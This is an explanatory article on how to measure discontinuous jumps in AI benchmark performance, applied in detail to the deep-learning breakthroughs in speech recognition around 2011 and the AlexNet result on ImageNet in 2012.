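# Sudden jumps in AI performance since the arrival of deep learning

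## What counts as a jump in performance and how its size is measured

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs that learn a task from examples. It uses a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of adjustable numerical units. Each layer combines the outputs of the layer before it and passes on the result, until the last layer gives an answer, such as that a picture shows a dog or that a sound is the vowel in "bed". During training, an algorithm compares each answer with the correct one and adjusts the units slightly to reduce the error. After many such corrections, the network can label pictures or sounds that were not among its examples.

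Around 2011 and 2012, deep networks sharply cut the error rates of programs that transcribe speech or label photographs. Older programs for both tasks relied on features, which were measurements of a picture or a stretch of sound computed with formulas that engineers had designed by hand. One such feature was the direction of the edges in each patch of an image. A statistical model then learned which measurements tended to go with which object or speech sound. Deep networks replaced the statistical model, and in image recognition they also learned their own features.

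People who study AI progress disagree about whether steps like these are normal. In *Performance Trends in AI*, srconstantin (2017) judged that deep learning had brought discontinuous advances in both speech and image recognition. In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, concluded that the advance in images was too small to count. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image contest both sources examined, was three to six years ahead of the earlier trend, short of the group's ten-year threshold. The disagreement matters for forecasting because anyone who predicts AI progress by extending a trend line assumes that jumps are rare.

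The evidence comes mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed tests with fixed scoring rules that researchers use to compare successive systems. For speech recognition, the usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If someone speaks ten words and the transcript has one wrong word and one extra word, the rate is 20%. For photographs, the score is often the top-5 error, which is the share of images whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses.

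### Measuring a jump in years

A jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance that lifts a performance measure well above the extrapolation of its earlier trend. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many extra years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain. The group calculated this for a survey of technologies from ship sizes to explosives, and its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the full procedure.

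In a hypothetical yearly contest for programs that label photographs, the best program mislabels 30% of them in year 1, 28% in year 4 and 26% in year 5. In year 6, a new program mislabels only 16%.

The measure here is the error rate of the best program so far. From year 1 to year 5 it fell by four percentage points in four years, so the earlier trend is one point a year. At that pace the error would have needed ten years to go from 26% to 16%, and would have arrived there in year 15. The new program arrived in year 6. It was nine years early, and that is the size of the jump. As a formula:

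size in years = (gain since the last result ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last result

AI Impacts uses the same calculation in its own example. A measure stands at 600 units and has been growing by two units a year. Five years later, a new development raises it to 800. At the previous rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years.

Because AI Impacts subtracts the time that really passed, it counts no jump when a field stands still for a century and then makes all of the expected progress at once. It also requires at least two earlier results, because there is otherwise no trend to depart from. It excludes measures that start from zero, because their first increase amounts to infinitely many years of progress, which is not very informative. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of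 the number of scooters of a new brand on the first day of production.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) classes a jump of 10 to 100 years as "moderate" and one of at least 100 years as "large". It separately labels a jump "robust" if, in a researcher's judgement, it clearly departs from a well-formed trend. When the earlier points are few or scattered, many lines fit them about equally well, so a new point far from the best guess may not be remarkable.

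These thresholds suit bridges and ships, whose records go back a long way, much better than AI benchmarks, because an error rate cannot fall below zero. If the error in the invented contest had been falling by three points a year when it reached 26%, a perfect program in year 6 would have gained 26 points, or less than nine years of progress. Subtracting the one year that passed leaves less than eight, which is short of the ten-year threshold. So on a fast-moving benchmark, the absence of a ten-year jump is weak evidence that the gain was small.

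### Choices that make a jump appear or vanish

The nine-year figure depends on measuring errors in percentage points. AI Impacts thinks this is a poor scale, because moving from 50% wrong to 49% is surely easier than moving from 2% to 1%. It suggests using the log error, which is the logarithm of the error rate and counts each halving of errors as an equal step. It also suggests the reciprocal, one divided by the error rate, which is the number of images a program processes per mistake. The invented contest gives a different result on each scale.

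| Scale | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 26% | 16% | 9 years |
| Log error (base 2) | −1.74 | −1.94 | −2.64 | 12.6 years |
| Images per mistake | 3.33 | 3.85 | 6.25 | 17.8 years |

The programs are the same in every row, but the result falls below AI Impacts' threshold on the raw scale and above it on the other two.

The choice of scale also affects how progress after a jump looks. Accuracy has to flatten as it nears 100%, however fast the remaining errors disappear. srconstantin first wrote that image recognition was slowing down, because each year added fewer percentage points of accuracy than the last. *More on Progress in Image Recognition* (srconstantin, 2017) withdrew the claim because progress on the contest looked roughly straight on log error. Log error seems the sensible default for tasks of this kind, though a jump that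 appears on several scales deserves more trust than one that appears only on a particular scale.

Newer benchmarks often have no good default for measuring the size of a jump. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that suddenly gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more of them. Its mathematical ability may have improved greatly, or the 60 problems may have been similar and all required one skill it previously lacked. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at which problems the model solved, not just its score.

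Smooth improvement in overall performance can also hide abrupt changes in individual skills. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a theory that a model learns its abilities in separate units, each possibly quite suddenly. Some units come up more often than others in the training data, so the model learns them at different times and its overall error still falls smoothly. On this theory, performance would jump on a test of one skill but not on a test of all skills together.

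Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that equal steps on any existing AI scale represent equal gains in ability. One of his examples is the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, Opus 4.6 added more than all earlier progress in AI. Measured on a logarithmic scale, it added about 1.3 doublings. Lewis raises a related objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale on which the research organisation Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks. The sizes of its steps depend on an assumed S-shaped curve that links ability to score. His argument weakens precise claims about size more than it weakens the ranking of models, which mostly stays the same when the scale changes.

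Whether a jump appears can depend on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had 20 language models design experiments for eight AI research tasks and scored the runs in two ways. One score compares how much computing time the model and the best human expert needed to reach the same result. By that measure, the leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until a sharp break in December 2025, and every 3 months after it. The other score is the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time. It doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break. Both measures are legitimate, but they can give different results because late improvements to a solution are slow to find, so a slightly better result may be equivalent to many hours of computing. With only eight tasks the uncertainty is wide, but either measure alone would give a misleading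 picture of how general the break was.

Estimating the earlier trend also takes judgement, because AI Impacts uses the average rate between the first and last results of a chosen stretch. If the stretch in the invented contest begins in year 4, the old pace is two points a year and the jump shrinks from nine years to four. Noise can change the result about as much. If the best program of year 5 had, by bad luck, scored 27% instead of 26%, the old pace would have been three quarters of a point a year, and the jump would have grown from nine years to almost 14.

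AI benchmarks usually have short records. AlexNet's contest had been held only twice before, and AI Impacts calls the shape of that trend entirely ambiguous. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range*, also by AI Impacts, notes that a similar contest called Pascal VOC had run since 2005. A researcher could use its results to extend the trend further back, but its images and categories were different, and joining two benchmarks into one trend requires further assumptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, joins benchmarks by using models that took several of the same tests to place all the tests on one scale.

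The size of a jump also depends on what the new result is compared with. Suppose the laboratory behind the new program in year 6 has an older program that learned from the same photographs and gets 32% wrong. Switching to the new method halves the laboratory's errors. This is a same-conditions comparison. The data and the surrounding system stay fixed, so the difference comes from the method. The same program cuts errors by 38% compared with the record of 26%, which another team reached by whatever means it had. This is a best-system comparison, and it measures how far the field as a whole moved. The same-conditions gain is larger here because the laboratory's old program had a higher error rate than the record holder. It can also be smaller, for example if the new program had ten times as many photographs to learn from as the record holder, because part of its lead over the record would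 then come from the extra photographs.

Published charts differ in how they handle results obtained under different conditions. The AI Index (2019), a yearly survey of the field, separated out image systems trained only on the contest's training data. Ho and colleagues mix tests that Epoch AI ran under consistent conditions with outside results for which the supporting software often varied from model to model, so some of the movement in such a series can come from the test conditions.

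Finally, the size of a jump depends on what the horizontal axis measures. AI Impacts measures jumps in years, which assumes the obvious choice, calendar time. On that axis, a program can jump ahead simply because someone spent far more on it. An alternative is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Suppose that in the invented contest, each tenfold increase in compute had always cut the error by three points. If the new program used a thousand times as much compute as its predecessor, nine of its ten points of improvement were to be expected, and the jump almost disappears on a chart against compute.

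srconstantin had this worry about the deep-learning jumps themselves, and was not sure that they went beyond the returns to extra processing power. The same essay ties a step in the ratings of chess programs in 2008 to better hardware, with no deep learning involved. When AI Impacts called for research on programs that play the board game Go, it asked for the gain in playing strength "adjusted for hardware", a request that *Discontinuous Progress* reproduces.

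Ho and colleagues write the relation as an equation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the methods. Using more compute moves a model along the line, while a better method raises b and shifts the whole line up. A jump against time may come from either, but a jump against compute suggests a better method or better data, which also raises b. Some breaks appear on more than one axis. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted their efficiency measure against both the ECI and release dates, and found the break at the same model. Developers also plot scores against model size, the number of adjustable values in a network. These plots can show a steep rise that doesn't appear as a jump over time, if models of the intermediate sizes came out years apart.

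### Level shifts, changes of pace and surprise

In the invented contest, the change in error in year 7 matters as much as the change in year 6. If the error goes back to falling by one point a year, the new method brought a level shift, a one-off gain after which progress continues at its old pace. The field then stays nine years ahead of the old trend. If the error now falls by three points a year, the new method also brought a change of pace, and the lead over the old trend grows every year. Over a decade, the gain from the change of pace can easily exceed the gain from the initial jump.

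Statisticians who study the effects of a new law or a school closure face the same problem, and they have a standard tool for it, segmented regression. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* gives the model as

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX + ε

T is time measured from the event, and X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ the old slope, β₂ the shift in level, β₃ the change in slope, and ε the noise. Estimating both slopes takes at least two measurements on each side of the event, and far more if the data are noisy. So on the day of a record, it is impossible to tell from the record alone whether the pace has changed. AI Impacts generally waits for the third point of an apparently faster trend before treating the faster pace as the new normal.

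The pace of progress can also change without a jump. Land speed records rose by about 1.8 miles per hour a year before the first jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years of progress when it measured the records against one straight line through the whole history, but it found four moderate jumps when it split the history into several straight lines.

Detecting a faster pace early is harder than it looks on a chart. Ho and colleagues tested their own detector on simulated data. When they doubled the pace of progress, the detector usually picked up the change within two or three months at moderate noise. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The detector also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulated histories that had none, so a detection is little more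 than a reason to look further. The timing of product launches can also mislead, since many small upgrades make a chart look busier than a few large ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guards against this by filling in daily values between record-setting models, and one of the curves it fits allows for both a level shift and a change of slope.

Many discussions also bring in whether a change was expected. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes continuity as a matter of whether AI improves "smoothly and predictably or through sudden, unexpected jumps". Whether a change was sudden can be judged from the data, but whether it was unexpected depends on who was watching and what they knew. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a large jump in the speed of the crossing on AI Impacts' figures. But aeroplanes had been faster than ships for years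 and lacked only the range, so someone who followed their range could have seen it coming. It is at least as common for steady progress to surprise people. In the invented contest without its new program, the error falls by one point a year. Someone who reads the results in year 1 and not again until year 15 finds that the error has fallen from 30% to 16%, and may well be astonished even though the trend never changed.

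## Speech recognition from 2009 to 2012

In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) cut a speech recogniser's word error rate on recorded phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5% by replacing one component with a deep network and changing nothing else. Their group at Microsoft already had another recogniser, without a deep network, that had an error rate of 18.6% on the same calls. The 2011 result is therefore a jump compared with the first recogniser, but not compared with the second.

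### How a recogniser worked before 2011

A recogniser first cuts a recording into short, overlapping slices. A new slice typically starts every 10 milliseconds and lasts about 25 milliseconds, according to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*. For each slice, the program computes a few dozen numbers that roughly describe how strong the sound is at different frequencies.

The program then looks for the words that best explain this stream of numbers. It treats each word as a chain of phones, the individual sounds of speech, and divides each phone into a beginning, a middle and an end. A hidden Markov model moves through these stages, called states, in order. In "bed", it might spend three slices in the first state of the "b", two in the next, and so on to the end of the "d". It can stay in a state for as many slices as necessary, so it can handle both fast and slow speech. The states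 are "hidden" because the recording contains only sounds, and the program has to infer which state produced each sound.

A phone also sounds different depending on the phones next to it. The "e" in "bed" starts differently from the "e" in "led", because the mouth is coming from a different position. Recognisers therefore kept a separate model of each phone for each pair of neighbours. English has about 40 phones, so there are tens of thousands of combinations, and most are too rare to learn from. Engineers therefore let similar combinations share states. The Microsoft recogniser had 9,304 of these context-dependent states.

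A Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves, scored how well a slice fitted each state. The curves' centres and widths came from the training speech, and Microsoft used 40 curves per state. A separate language model estimated how likely each word was given the two words before it. A search algorithm then looked for the word sequence with the best combined score.

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) set out the shared views of four research groups, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The groups thought Gaussian mixtures were so successful that any new method would struggle to beat them. But they also noted that a mixture needs a great many bell curves to model points close to the surface of a sphere, even though a few numbers, such as the sphere's centre and radius, can describe them. Speech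 can probably also be described with few numbers, because a fairly small number of movements in the mouth and throat produce it. The usual mixtures also gained little from using several slices of speech at once, because they work best when their input numbers are uncorrelated, and adjacent slices are very alike.

Researchers had already tried replacing the Gaussian mixture with neural networks in the early 1990s. Those networks had only one or two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and they chose among plain phones. Yu, Seide and Li (2012) recall that researchers had long assumed thousands of context-dependent states were too many for a network to tell apart.

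The early neural networks did not replace the mixtures, but they remained in use as a source of extra features. In 2004, seven years before the Microsoft result, Stolcke, Chen and colleagues added such features to their recogniser for a government test, and its word error rate fell from 20.3% to 18.3% (*Recent Innovations in Speech-to-Text Transcription at SRI-ICSI-UW*, 2006). They had first estimated that training the networks on 2,000 hours of speech would take 18 months, and they needed several shortcuts to make it practical.

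### Progress before deep networks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had long run tests in which laboratories transcribed the same recordings. Progress under the old method was sometimes fast. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) report in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* that the lowest word error rate on broadcast news fell by about a sixth in one year, from 16.2% to 13.5%.

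Phone calls between strangers were much harder. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) cites milestone error rates of 43% for a strong recogniser in 1995, 19.3% for a Cambridge University system in 2000, and 15.2% for IBM's winning entry in a 2004 evaluation. The error rate therefore fell at a compound rate of about 15% a year from 1995 to 2000 and about 6% a year from 2000 to 2004. The 6% figure is rough because the 2004 evaluation used different calls from the one in 2000.

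NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page lists telephone speech in its tests up to 2004, but only meeting speech from 2005 to 2009. The page therefore doesn't show whether progress on phone calls had stalled in the years just before deep networks arrived. A flat stretch on a chart of those years could mean that nobody ran the test.

Much of the late progress came from more elaborate systems. The 2004 recogniser that Stolcke and colleagues describe ran two parallel chains of recognition steps on different features. Each chain adjusted to the other's output, and the system merged their results twice. Processing could take almost 20 times as long as the recording, and the team had arrived at the layout through several years of trial and error. Individual refinements reduced errors only slightly. Features that detect whether the vocal cords are vibrating cut errors by about 2%, and a language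 model based on grammar cut them by 3% to 8%. A 2009 review of the field by Baker, Deng and colleagues still listed the use of several algorithms in parallel and in sequence among the fruitful recent ideas.

### Phones in 2009 and search queries in 2010

Deep networks first did well in 2009 on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences in which programs have to identify the phones, or individual speech sounds. Hinton and colleagues list phone error rates of 24.4% or more for earlier methods, 22.4% for a deep network with six layers and 20.7% for one with eight. The eight-layer network used a less processed version of the sound. Engineers had designed the usual features to be roughly uncorrelated to suit Gaussian mixture models, but neural networks did not need this.

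This result was not a decisive win for deep networks. At about the same time, a group led by Sainath achieved a similar improvement on TIMIT without them, by borrowing refinements from large-vocabulary recognisers. A Gaussian-mixture system with these refinements had an error rate of 21.7%, better than the six-layer network. Gains on TIMIT had also often failed to carry over to larger tasks.

In 2010, researchers moved closer to real use by applying a deep network to spoken queries from Microsoft's Bing search application. The queries included background noise, music, accents and hesitations, and the researchers had 24 hours of speech for training. The crucial change from TIMIT was that the network scored 761 context-dependent states directly instead of plain phones. It got 30.4% of the sentences wrong, against 36.2% for a strong Gaussian-mixture system, a relative reduction of 16%. One wrong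 word makes the whole query count as an error, so these figures are not comparable with word error rates.

### The 2011 experiment

Seide and colleagues then applied the same method to Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations. They had 309 hours of training speech, about 13 times as much as in the Bing work. The network had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each. It took in 11 slices at a time, the current one and five on either side, and scored 9,304 states.

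The hidden Markov model stayed, and so did the language model and the search. Only the scoring changed, and even there a small conversion was necessary. A network gives the probability of each state once it has seen the slice, while a hidden Markov model needs the probability of the slice if the state is known. Bayes' rule links the two:

score of the slice for a state = probability of the state given the slice ÷ overall frequency of the state

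The formula leaves out a factor that is the same for every state and so does not affect which state scores highest. Without the division, states such as silence could get high scores everywhere simply because they are common.

Training also relied on the old method. The researchers first trained an ordinary Gaussian-mixture recogniser and used it to label every slice of the training speech with a state. The network learned to predict these labels. Midway through training, the researchers relabelled the speech with the network and continued with the better labels. Training took about 20 sweeps through the data and about 30 days, even with graphics processors.

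On the main test, a set of phone calls from a 2003 NIST evaluation, the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a relative cut of 33%. On four sets that resembled the training speech less, the network achieved relative cuts of 22% to 28%. Errors fell from 37.6% to 27.5% on another portion of the 2003 calls, which included mobile phones, and from 33.9% to 24.4% on recorded teleconferences. If the gain had come from fitting the peculiarities of one collection, it would probably have shrunk much more on these other sets.

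The researchers used a second set of calls, from a 2000 evaluation, while developing the system. They learned only later that 36 of the 40 speakers in this set also appear in the training speech, though in different conversations. IBM's *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) warns that this overlap makes recognisers look deceptively good. However, it seems to have affected the comparison between the old and new systems little. The relative cut in errors was 32% on the 2000 calls and 33% on the 2003 calls, which share no speakers with the training speech.

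### Which changes produced the gain

*Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, a follow-up by Seide, Li and colleagues from later in 2011, shows how the error rate changed as they built the network step by step. Each network row in the table adds one change to the row above it.

| Recogniser | 2000 calls | 2003 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, 309 hours | 23.6% | 27.4% |
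| Network with one hidden layer | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| Five neighbouring slices on each side | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| New training labels from the network | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| About two thirds of the weights set to zero | 16.1% | 18.5% |

A network with one hidden layer did worse than the Gaussian mixtures until it was also given neighbouring slices, which put it about 5% ahead on the 2000 calls. Most of the lead came from adding layers. The seven-layer network had about as many adjustable values as the one-layer network but made 24% fewer errors. Making the single layer much wider barely helped, and with 16,000 units it got 22.1% of the words wrong. Going beyond seven layers also barely helped, and networks with nine and 11 layers both got 17.0% of the words wrong.

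The table doesn't show how much each change contributed on its own, because the researchers added them in one fixed order. It also doesn't show the large effect of scoring context-dependent states instead of plain phones, because all of its networks scored the full 9,304 states, including the one-layer network that lost to the Gaussian mixtures. The evidence for that effect comes mainly from the Bing experiments, in which networks that scored context-dependent states clearly beat networks that scored phones.

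Pre-training mattered surprisingly little. In pre-training, the layers learn one at a time to model patterns in unlabelled speech, before training on labelled speech begins. Many researchers had thought this was what made deep networks trainable, and Yu and colleagues still called it a key enabler in 2012. But in the follow-up experiments, leaving it out made results worse by nearly two percentage points with two or three hidden layers and by only 0.3 points with seven. In retrospect, Hinton and colleagues attributed most of the gain to the neighbouring slices and the context-dependent states, and thought pre-training was useful mainly when labelled speech is scarce.

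### The same result under two comparisons

The 33% cut comes from comparing the two recognisers under the same conditions. Both learned from the same 309 hours of speech, used the same language model, and went through each call once without adjusting to the speaker's voice. The gain was very large by the standards of the field, since the refinements in the 2004 recogniser had brought between 2% and 10% each.

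The deep network's lead was much smaller against the Microsoft group's strongest older recogniser, which had learned from 2,000 hours of speech. The older system went through each call several times, adapted to the speaker and combined the results of different passes. It got 18.6% of the words wrong on the 2003 calls, compared with 18.5% for the deep network. On the 2000 calls, it got 17.1% wrong, compared with 16.1% for the network.

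Other laboratories' systems were probably at least as accurate as the 2011 network. Seide and colleagues noted error rates of 17% to 18% on similar, more recent tests. Stolcke and colleagues had reached 17.5% on the 2004 evaluation calls, and IBM 15.2% in the same evaluation. Nobody ran the 2011 network on those calls, so the systems can't be strictly ranked. But if error rates had kept falling by 6% a year after 2004, the best systems would have reached about 10% by 2011. Compared with the best systems, the 2011 result was not a jump, and it may well have been behind the old trend.

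Even the gain measured under the same conditions looks moderate in years of progress. A 33% cut equals six to seven years at the pace of 2000 to 2004, or two and a half years at the faster pace of the late 1990s, both short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. These are loose estimates because they compare a gain over one laboratory's baseline with a trend in the field's best results. The gain would equal more years if progress had nearly stopped after 2004, which is possible given the missing tests.

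Comparing only the best systems hides a gain in efficiency. The network matched the elaborate recogniser with less than a sixth of the training speech and a single pass through each call. That reduction in the data and processing needed for a given accuracy was impressive, even though the best accuracy had hardly changed. Jaffe and Sherburn found a similar difference between gains in efficiency and gains in final quality.

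The same-conditions figure depends heavily on how refined the old system is. The follow-up paper added, one at a time, standard refinements to both methods and tested them on the 2000 calls.

| Refinements so far | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 17.0% | 41% |
| Features compressed to separate the sounds better | 26.5% | 17.1% | 35% |
| Extra training to avoid errors (mixtures only) | 23.6% | 17.1% | 28% |
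| Correction for the length of the speaker's vocal tract | 21.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Further adaptation to the speaker | 20.4% | 16.4% | 20% |

The Gaussian mixtures gained more than eight points from the refinements, while the network gained little more than half a point. The network had apparently learned much of what engineers had spent years adding by hand, including how to allow for vocal tracts of different lengths, which the researchers had not expected. The old method could therefore get part of the 33% gain in other ways. The networks in this table lack the new labels and the trimmed weights. With both, the fully adapted network scored 15.5%, which is 24% below the fully adapted mixtures. So about a quarter is a fairer figure than a third for what the network added to a well-equipped recogniser with the same training speech. The paper's conclusion gives a cut of more than 30% against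 mixtures with the first three refinements, which is more than its results support.

### When the gain reached the best systems

The follow-up paper also reported the first clear improvement over the group's own best recogniser. Once the network adapted to each speaker, its error rate on the 2003 calls fell to 16.9%, a relative reduction of 9% from the older system's 18.6%. It still used only 309 hours of speech. This was a modest advance, similar in size to many earlier refinements.

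In the joint paper of 2012, IBM's gains on broadcast news shrank in the same way as Microsoft's. With 50 hours of training speech, the deep network had an error rate of 17.5%, only 7% lower than the 18.8% of IBM's very refined Gaussian-mixture recogniser. In a related experiment, the researchers kept the Gaussian mixtures and used a deep network to supply their features. This cut errors by 17% at the first stage of refinement, but by 7% after all the refinements. With 430 hours of training speech, the cut was only 3%, from 16.0% to 15.5%. Merging the outputs of the old and new systems lowered the rate to 15.0%, so the two were making partly different mistakes.

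Google's Voice Input service transcribed search queries, short messages and emails from phones. A deep network trained on 5,870 hours of speech cut the word error rate from 16.0% to 12.3%, a relative reduction of 23%. The 16.0% came from Google's best Gaussian-mixture recogniser, which had learned from far more speech. The network was therefore compared with the best earlier system, at least within Google, and the result is the strongest evidence from 2012 that deep networks had advanced the state of the art.

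The difference between IBM's and Google's results probably comes from their old systems. Google's recogniser did not adapt to individual speakers. A spoken query lasts a few seconds and the user wants an answer at once, which leaves little time for adaptation or repeated passes. The simple recogniser is therefore close to the best available for voice search, and an improvement over it under the same conditions carries over almost fully to the product. This would explain why deep networks barely improved the best scores on research benchmarks but could feel like a sudden leap to people who built voice search. The pattern is not perfect, since a Google network for YouTube videos cut the error rate of an adapted Gaussian-mixture system by 9%, from 52.3% to 47.6%, even though the old error rate left plenty of room for improvement.

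Another improvement came in the same year. The early networks learned to label each slice of audio separately, although users need the whole sentence to be right. In *Scalable minimum Bayes risk training of deep neural network acoustic models*, Kingsbury, Sainath and Soltau (2012) found a way to train large networks on a measure of errors over whole utterances, a method that older recognisers had long used in some form. *Improvements to deep convolutional neural networks for LVCSR* (Sainath, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2013) reports that this cut errors by a further 10% to 15%. It also describes deep networks as the state of the art by then, with gains of 10% to 30% over the old method across a range of tasks.

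In the 2013 talk *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide put the gain on Switchboard at over 40% and called it "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in speech recognition. The claim is plausible for the comparison it rests on, between a recogniser that does not adapt to the speaker and a conventional baseline. Hinton and colleagues had considered the biggest single advance to be the algorithm that, nearly four decades earlier, made it possible to train hidden Markov models for real-world tasks.

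The best full systems thus adopted the new component gradually, between the end of 2011 and about 2013, as laboratories rebuilt their adaptation and training methods around it. In 2015, Saon and colleagues wrote that several laboratories easily reached error rates of 12% to 14% on the Switchboard benchmark, with much simpler systems than the one that won in 2004 with 15.2%.

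## Image recognition from 2010 to 2012

In 2012, a deep network now known as AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the test photographs in the ImageNet contest, 37% fewer than the best rival entry, which mislabelled 26.2%. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet and entered it under the name SuperVision in their team's first year in the contest. In speech recognition, by contrast, deep networks at first only matched the best older systems.

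### The contest

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs, sorted into about 22,000 categories. From 2010, its makers held a yearly contest on 1,000 of the categories. They gathered photographs from Flickr and search engines, then paid online workers to check that each one showed the right object (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). When they inspected 1,500 of the test photographs themselves, they found five wrong labels, too few to matter for error rates of 16% or 26%.

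In 2012, teams in the ImageNet contest received 1.28 million labelled photographs for training and another 50,000 for tuning their programs. The organisers kept the labels of the 100,000 test photographs secret. Pascal VOC, the older contest, had 20 categories and about 22,000 photographs that year. ImageNet's categories were also much finer, and included 120 breeds of dog, while Pascal VOC had a single category for all dogs.

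Each photograph had one official label, even if it showed several things. A program that answered "sofa" for a picture of a dog on a sofa could therefore be marked wrong even though the picture contained a sofa. ImageNet's rules allowed five guesses per photograph for this reason. A program that confused similar categories, such as two breeds of terrier, could also be marked correct if the right one was among its five guesses.

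The 1,000 categories changed in both 2011 and 2012, so each year's scores come from a slightly different test. In 2011 the organisers changed 321 categories, mostly to remove ones such as "New Zealand beach" that have no clear outline to draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog.

### Recognition with hand-designed features

The University of Oxford's 2012 ImageNet entry is typical of the older method. The program took many small patches from each photograph, at several sizes. It described each patch with colour statistics and with SIFT, a formula that records the directions of the edges in the patch.

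The Oxford team then combined these thousands of patch descriptions into one description of the whole photograph. They used a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves that speech recognisers also relied on. They fitted 1,024 curves to the patches and recorded how each photograph's patches deviated from them. The resulting list, a Fisher vector, had about 135,000 numbers for each of the two kinds of feature. A separate linear classifier for each category multiplied every number by a learned weight and added up the products. The category with the highest total was the program's first guess.

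By 2012, refinements to this method reduced errors only slightly. Oxford's basic entry had an error rate of 27.3%, and two further layers of classifiers lowered it to 27.0%. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, combined four kinds of feature. Its error rate was 27.0% when it added up their scores and 26.2% when it learned how much weight to give each. NEC had won in 2010 with an error rate of 28.2%, and Xerox in 2011 with 25.8%, both using methods of the same family.

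### How AlexNet worked

AlexNet took the colour values of the pixels as input and used no hand-designed features. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with about 60 million adjustable parameters in total.

A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small grids of weights. In AlexNet's first layer, each filter covered 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it had 363 weights. The program lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it and adds up the results. Then it moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. The totals form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. A filter has the same weights everywhere, so the network needs to learn a pattern only once to find it anywhere in the image.

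The first layer had 96 filters. After training, many of them responded to edges at a particular angle or to blobs of colour, so the network had learned features similar to the engineers'. Each later layer applied its filters to the previous layer's maps and could combine simple patterns into more complex ones. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) examined a very similar network in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* and found units in the fifth layer that responded to people or to text.

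AlexNet used rectified units, which output the total of their weighted inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise, or f(x) = max(0, x). Earlier networks had usually used an S-shaped function, which is nearly flat for large totals, so training changes the weights very slowly. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than one with S-shaped units.

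Pooling followed the first, second and fifth layers. It replaces each three-by-three neighbourhood of values in a map with the largest value. This makes the maps smaller and the network less sensitive to a pattern's exact position in the picture. In the last three layers, each unit took input from every unit in the layer before. The final layer had 1,000 outputs, each giving the probability of one category.

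A network with 60 million adjustable values can easily memorise 1.2 million photographs instead of learning what the objects look like. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes two main remedies. The first was to train on altered copies of the photographs, made by cutting a random 224-by-224-pixel square out of each 256-by-256 image, sometimes mirroring it, and shifting its colours slightly. The second was dropout, which switched off each unit in two of the fully connected layers with a probability of one half at every training step. A unit therefore could not rely on particular other units and had to learn something useful in combination with many different ones.

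The network was too large for the three gigabytes of memory on one graphics card. The team split the filters evenly between two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. Training went through the photographs about 90 times and took five to six days.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the effect of several of these choices, in percentage points of error.

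| Choice | First guess | Five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Full network on two cards, against one with half the filters on one card | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Damping a unit when other filters respond strongly at the same spot | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping neighbourhoods in pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Colour shifts in the training copies | over 1 | – |
| Any one of the middle layers | about 2 | – |
| Averaging the answers for ten crops of each test photograph | 1.5 | 1.3 |
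| Averaging five networks | – | 1.8 |

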